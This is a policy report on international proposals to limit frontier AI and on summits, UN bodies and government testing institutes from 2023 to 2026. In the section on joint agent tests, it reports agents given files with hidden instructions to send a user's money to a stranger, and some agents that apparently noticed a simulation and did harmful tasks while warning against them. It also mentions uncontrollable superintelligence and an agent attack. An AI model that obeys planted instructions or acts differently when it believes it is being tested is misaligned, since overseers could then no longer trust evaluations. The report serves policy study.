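| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | Risky training runs, and chip sales to states without approved rules | The pace of frontier development |
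| Main figures | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ operations | At least 98.5% of chips at audited sites |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Loss of access to advanced chips | Destruction of computing capacity built since the deal |
| Duration | Unlimited, with 12 months' notice to leave | Years or decades to build | Delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the scenario |

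### The draft treaty

The draft treaty's ban would cover models that are already well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount of training. Developers could keep using their existing models, but any further training run on them could not exceed 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because governments would then have to control its everyday use as well as new training.

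Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full theoretical speed, 16 of these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 100,000 would take less than three hours.

The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ a little over four years from now.

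An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the council calls for an inspection, but either member could block inspections on its own territory by refusing to agree to them. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both countries run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and by forbidding members to interfere with satellites and other remote sensing.

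Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed political status. It isn't a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The most contentious part of the draft is its provision for Protective Actions. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a state from building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. These measures could be used against members, non-members and states that have left, and members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed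 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to tolerate an attack on its own data centres just because it had agreed to the provision.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They sketch a hypothetical path towards it in six stages:

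1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.
2. The two governments set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
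4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, with the safeguards in place.

The first two stages consist of trust-based promises and confidence-building measures. Both governments could complete these stages and benefit from them without ever accepting a limit on development.

### Four institutions built around chip supply

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a system that relies more on rewards than on threats. National regulators would begin by requiring notice of large training runs and might later require approval. An International AI Agency would check that national rules met common standards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips. The fourth institution, the allied public-private partnership described earlier, would train frontier models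 itself.

This design gets its leverage from the chip supply chain, where many steps depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporters, has six to 59 manufacturers. However, a country that can make enough advanced chips at home has much less reason to join. The partnership also leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase. It would then ask China to accept rules that the United States and its allies had already written, and China might well see those rules as a means of exclusion.

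The 10²⁶ threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier models. Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that their threshold should fall, because a given amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

### Plan A

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes four principles behind Plan A. The United States and China would slow down, let each other see what their developers were doing, allow companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, and keep progress reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan needs no global regulator.

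Reversibility is the most unusual of these principles. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing it, perhaps with kill switches installed in the new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's homeland. Cheating would be less tempting because the cheater would lose its newest chips. But a government that planned to break the deal could use the kill switches first, so both sides would need confidence that neither could destroy the other's capacity and keep its own.

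Auditing would not cover every chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts at least 98.5% of each country's chips in audited "white sites". If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be 75,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days at full theoretical speed. Kokotajlo responds that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is less reassuring during a pause, when the open projects would not be advancing.

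The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that governments are likely to adopt the plan. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors each put the chance of adoption at between 3% and 15%, and that they estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. The draft treaty is open to the same objection, since Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

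### When a limit should end

Governments would limit compute to prevent certain harms, but the number of operations in a training run is only a measurable proxy for the danger. Finke therefore argues that signatories have to agree on why they are limiting AI before they can say when the limit should end.

Suppose one government signs an agreement because it fears losing control of AI, and another signs mainly because it fears mass unemployment. A breakthrough in controlling AI systems might satisfy the first government but would not address the second's concern. If they had never discussed their reasons, the first would consider the agreement finished and the second would accuse it of abandoning a promise.

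Finke assumes that NATO members and China have capped training compute, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Signatories could raise the cap in steps as conditions were met, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an AI treaty should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that specified which achievements would end it. They mostly set out how a country could leave when the goal had not been met.

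Finke judges possible conditions by four standards: whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave each state (sovereignty), and whether they have worked before (precedent). Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
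|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

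No option does well on every standard. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the level of danger, and companies could prepare to race as soon as it passed. An absence of incidents would show that existing models were fairly safe, but not that larger ones would be. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

Of the conditions for ending a treaty, progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, comes closest to the treaty's aim, but it is hard to measure. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, it would have relaxed its limits because of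 evidence that soon proved inadequate.

An expert council could make the judgement instead, but governments might dispute its view of which risks matter most. They would probably find it easier to accept a council that answered narrower questions, such as whether researchers could explain all of a model's outputs.

Finke recommends imposing the limit first and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. They would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set binding restrictions two years later. Finke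 would instead impose restrictions from the start, because AI moves faster than ozone depletion.

The draft treaty suggests conditions for ending its limits, such as a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, but leaves the details open. Since its council changes the rules only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in force indefinitely. Negotiators would have to weigh that risk against the opposite one under Finke's plan, where a government that wanted the limits to lapse could refuse both the proposed conditions and an extension.

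The two designs also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would allow it in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Signatories could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Their rule protects much better against breakout, but a government may hesitate to sign a treaty that it can leave only by losing that computing capacity.

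### What a leading state could do alone

A state with a lead in AI might try to reassure its rivals without an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide such an advantage, but fear of it could be dangerous whether or not it does.

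Restraint here means deciding not to threaten a rival's survival, even with the power to do so. It differs from a pause because the United States could practise it while continuing to develop AI.

A rival has reason to doubt such a promise. Overwhelming power would make the usual penalties for breaking it seem small, and the aims of the government that made it could change once that government had such power or a new president took office.

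Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and the damage to its reputation from breaking a promise not to seek it at 10. The promise won't restrain it. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help much either, because the money is gone whatever the government does later, and an aggressive government would gladly spend it to avoid a war until it was ready to dominate. A signal works only if the government would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from dominance, or if it gives up the ability to dominate.

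Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave.
- The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- Congress could require consultation before any first strike and tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action.
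- The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

The weaker measures are easier to adopt. A specification can change, and users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A law on war powers would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-assisted strike that was over in hours and involved no soldiers. Placing chips abroad would give a country something substantial to lose, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up that much control today. A country that had already gained enormous power from AI might also consider the value of the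 chips trivial.

A stronger guarantee would be to build AI systems that couldn't help with domination at all. To believe it, a rival would have to verify how the known systems behaved and confirm that no secret ones existed. Ordinary scientific research by those systems might also produce new weapons.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would struggle to prove its restraint to a rival that is certain it will gain decisive power alone. Proving restraint is more feasible if the rival is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, or how the United States would use it. In that case, reassurance only has to make a preventive war look worse than waiting.

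Close ties between developers and the state make this harder. Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although a private company, Google DeepMind, had built it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have since received American military contracts worth up to $200 million. A company's promise of restraint would therefore reassure Beijing only if the US government backed it.

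### Developers' support for a slower pace

Finke recounts that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their doubt is understandable, because the benefits of stopping alone would be brief. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before others reached the frontier.

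Developers' safety policies set conditions that a model must meet before release, but meeting them doesn't prove that it would be safe to build much more powerful systems. Finke suggests that developers could help by publishing conditions they would consider sufficient to prove this. Governments could use these as a starting point for deciding when to relax a limit. But companies would have an interest in setting conditions they could easily meet, which is a good reason for governments to make the final decision.

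### Objections to limits on development

*Limits protect those already ahead.* A compute cap could prevent newcomers from training a model as good as those already in use. The usual reply is that frontier training is becoming too expensive for newcomers anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that it will require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which only the largest companies could afford. Plan A would deliberately let several companies and countries catch up. The draft treaty does less to address the problem. Scher and colleagues say the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty, but developers could keep using existing models that nobody else could legally match. The treaty would also give the United States and China vetoes that other members would lack.

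*Limits concentrate power.* Governments could misuse chip registries and checks on researchers to control their citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that several critics described Plan A's rules as a "global panopticon", but rejects the comparison. The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold somewhat supports this reply, because hardly any individual owns that much hardware.

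Scher and colleagues also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see a definite increase in state power to prevent a speculative danger. Monitoring researchers raises a more serious concern than the chip rules because it targets people for what they know.

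One objection to limits is that they reward cheating, because an honest country gives up progress while a dishonest one continues in secret. Scher replies in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builder along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage.

This argument deters only governments that believe it. A government that expected to keep control would still think it could gain by cheating, as in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world. The argument also doesn't apply to smaller violations, such as secretly training a somewhat better model for cyber operations, which could give a government an advantage with little risk to itself. Scher and colleagues don't rely on shared fear alone, so their draft includes inspections and the threat of force. They accept that leaders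 might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

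## What the multilateral forums have produced, 2023 to 2026

While researchers drafted treaties, governments signed more modest agreements at summits, in the G7, at the United Nations and in Shanghai. All of them rely on trust, since no signatory has agreed to let another inspect its AI developers. Useful points of comparison are who signed, what they promised, who checks compliance, and what changed afterwards.

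### Four summits

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop policies on them | Nobody |
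| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies, later 20 | Governments: to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. Companies: to publish safety frameworks and respect their own risk limits | Nobody for the governments; the companies report on themselves |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | Nobody |
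| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | Nobody |

The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its main distinction is still that both the United States and China signed it. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before release.

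The Bletchley summit had visible results. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States announced one of its own. Governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team published the first full edition in January 2025.

In Seoul, ministers promised to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without adequate safeguards. Agreed thresholds of this kind would have come close to a testable red line. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the summit adopted none. China attended in Seoul but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

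At the Paris summit, France broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

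The United States signed again in New Delhi, though its delegation said at the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration consists of voluntary initiatives, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk declined. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

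### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

The companies' promises in Seoul went further than the governments'. Each signatory said it would publish a framework that set out when a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk from its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The original 16 companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China.

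Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and none of the Chinese signatories was among them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a number or threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop.

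Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points, but they scored much lower on protecting model weights.

The two results aren't directly comparable because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, whereas Wang and colleagues graded what companies had disclosed about their conduct. Neither team could inspect the companies' internal practices, so a company with an excellent framework would score well with Stelling and colleagues even if it ignored the framework, and a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would score badly with Wang and colleagues.

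A more regular record may soon be available. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced in July 2026 that it would build a public database of what organisations do to make AI trustworthy and publish an annual assessment based on it. The database will begin to track actions that come out of international summits and should open to the public in spring 2027, but it will rely on organisations to report their own actions.

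### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The code calls for testing models before and after release, reporting their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights.

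The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer did.

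This is a little stronger than an unsupported promise, because the answers are public and rivals, journalists or former employees might contradict a false one. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a company can decline to take part without penalty. The code also has limited authority outside the group that wrote it. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, counts the G7 and the OECD among the comparatively exclusive forums where international AI governance had developed until then.

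### The network of testing institutes

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, argues that the network of government testing institutes is one of the most tangible products of the summits. China is not among the network's ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

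Leaders at the Seoul summit endorsed the idea of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. In their mission statement, members planned to study the risks of advanced AI, develop common ways to test it, and issue guidance. They would share the results of domestic tests "as appropriate", which left each government free to withhold them.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The members presented this as a return to their long-term priorities. It followed the Trump administration's renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, which also removed the word "safety".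 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that a related industry consortium later dropped the word too.

A change of name is weak evidence that an organization's work has changed. The American consortium, for example, still plans a task group on chemical and biological security. The network's later publications are more informative, and they deal almost entirely with methods of measurement. After the San Diego meeting where they changed the network's name, members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that testers should state how uncertain the results are. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions members had not agreed on, including how much information testers should share.

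The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document. It advises independent testers on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance leaves each government to decide what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

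The Canadian institute has argued that testers should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is sensible for public safety, but rival governments would most want to compare results on these same subjects, so a future agreement would need a confidential way to exchange those results.

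### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint testing exercises, which show how well institutes in different countries can run the same test and agree on the result. The US, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in early 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

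Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which worked as follows:

1. The institutes collected 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public datasets, but Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
2. They translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin Chinese.
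3. Singapore gave the tasks to two agents, each with simulated tools, so that nothing they did could cause real harm.
4. Two other AI models and human annotators judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, hidden in a file the agent had to read. A third kind left out important information, so the safe response was to ask for clarification.

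The larger, closed model behaved more safely than the smaller, open one in every language. However, the institutes' main aim was to improve the testing method rather than to evaluate agents or languages. They didn't name the models they tested, so the exercise put no developer under pressure.

Its most useful result is that the AI judges disagreed with the human annotators, usually by being too lenient. One judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the judges classified a request for the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless.

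The institutes were also unsure how realistic their tests were. Some agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation and carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. The annotators found at least seven such cases in English alone. A government could cite any of these problems to contest an unfavourable result.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with 40 and 79 tasks, and tried each task ten times. They then changed one setting at a time:

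- Removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.
- Nor did changing the instructions.
- A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced the success of one model but not the other.
- The choice of puzzle set mattered most, because one set was much harder than the other.

These results are more encouraging for an international agreement. The agent has to find a hidden piece of text in each puzzle, so nobody needs to judge whether it has succeeded. Rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on whether a model can break into a test system than on whether it behaved responsibly, though they would still have to choose the same puzzles.

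The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, although the institutes used CAISI's version of the harder puzzle set. Whether it took part in the second is less clear. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the multilingual part, doesn't list it among the nine participants, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count it as a participant in the exercise as a whole. They found no joint test after July 2025, so the network has published none since it changed its name.

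### Who runs the tests and who supplies them

Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten institutes did in the three exercises. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and access to models. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's part in the design grew. In the multilingual exercise it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the agent exercise it wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

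A state that only contributes questions must trust another state's account of the answers. That may be acceptable between friendly institutes, but would not work as a check between rivals. To verify a result independently, an institute would need its own computing power and the right to use the model again after the exercise.

### Whose permission the institutes need

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights and anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. The institutes can therefore examine these models without asking Beijing. The most capable American models are closed, and only their developers can provide access before release. In the autumn of 2026, it became clear that the institutes also depend on the White House for this access.

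In late September the Trump administration asked leading American developers to stop giving new models to the UK's AISI before release. It argued that the United States should be the first to test these systems because the companies were American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

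The administration reversed its request about two weeks later, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. American companies may now give the institute early access without conflict with the White House. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Narayan's answer when a reporter asked how long this would last: "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

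AISI is the best-funded body of its kind and belongs to one of America's closest allies. If a request from Washington was enough to interrupt its work, the other institutes have little reason to expect better treatment. Britain had no treaty right to access and recovered it through political influence. A tester that depends on a government or company for access also has a reason to avoid conclusions that might annoy it, though nobody has shown that AISI has done so.

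### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

Fewer than 30 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the testing network has ten members. The United Nations, by contrast, set out to include every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI. It also created an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could discuss the panel's findings.

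The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve independently of their governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members. The panel published a preliminary report a week before the first Dialogue and warned that current safeguards couldn't keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The panel can publish evidence but has no power to inspect developers or demand information from them.

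The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. It did not ask governments to sign anything. EJIL: Talk! compared the governments' statements and found disagreement about basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The statements also contained very little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace and security.

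The Dialogue's mandate makes that gap hard to close, because it covers only civilian AI. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). A forum restricted to civilian uses can't discuss much of what makes AI developers strategic assets.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She urged groups of countries to act on risks to children without waiting for all members to agree.

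The UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission that week, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, and it has no regulatory role. Critics objected that it had no members from civil society or universities.

So far, the UN process has produced a source of evidence and a date for the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. A panel with members from every region could still help negotiators by giving them a joint assessment of the risks.

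### China's organisation in Shanghai

Nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China, which had proposed the organization a year earlier, was one of them. The other signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No G7 member is among the signatories named in news reports.

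The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or accept inspection, and the members have not publicly accepted any limit on what their developers may build.

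President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, 17 July. He called for greater awareness of AI's risks and said AI must stay under human control. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He criticised the United States without naming it, saying he opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported.

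It is unclear how the new organisation will fit with the UN. Its founding agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape global governance from outside the UN system. The organisation could supply training and equipment that the UN can't afford, or it could give China a group of supporters in UN negotiations. The promised training places are the easiest commitment to check because they can be counted.

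### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that their own products could become uncontrollable. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

Altman said the most important decisions about AI couldn't be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and asked governments to cooperate. Amodei's requests were more specific. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he called for:

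- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better means of evaluation and verification;
- an international system for reporting serious incidents.

This list includes a red line, technical standards and incident handling, but no limit on development. Amodei did promise that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026), but the company would decide for itself how much was necessary.

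Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Council that the world needs open-source AI for its defence. He based this on his company's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer, when it used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions. But no government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so relying on open-source AI would make it harder to enforce the rules that Amodei wanted.

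The governments' replies differed widely. Britain and France wanted stronger international rules, and Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share best practices. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council cannot pass a binding measure that either opposes.

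Support for an international body continued to grow among scientists. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for one that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They considered companies' voluntary commitments insufficient (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

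### Why Washington resists global rules and Beijing supports them

President Donald Trump set out the American position at the UN the day before the briefing. He said he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States was well ahead of China and he intended to keep it there. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he also promised to be careful. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, his government's 2025 plan already aimed to spread American AI abroad and keep allies supporting its effort to stay ahead of China.

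The United States has understandable reasons to avoid a global regulator. American companies build most of the leading models, so they would bear most of the restrictions. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and most have no frontier developer to protect. A regulator would also need information about models that American agencies use for intelligence work.

These reasons apply more to outside control than to cooperation. The testing network now shares best practices, as Kratsios recommended, which may explain why the United States remained a member after it turned against "safety" as a label. The administration has also accepted some rules at home. The Business Times reported that in October 2026 its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Domestic reporting isn't an international commitment, but a government has to know about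 incidents before it can warn other countries about them.

China's support for UN-centred rules also matches its interests. Many members of the Group of 77 want the technology and training that China offers, so China can expect allies in a forum where every state has a vote. If Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security became an accepted principle, it would weaken the case for American chip controls. Because the UN works slowly, China can support its role without expecting it to limit Chinese developers soon.

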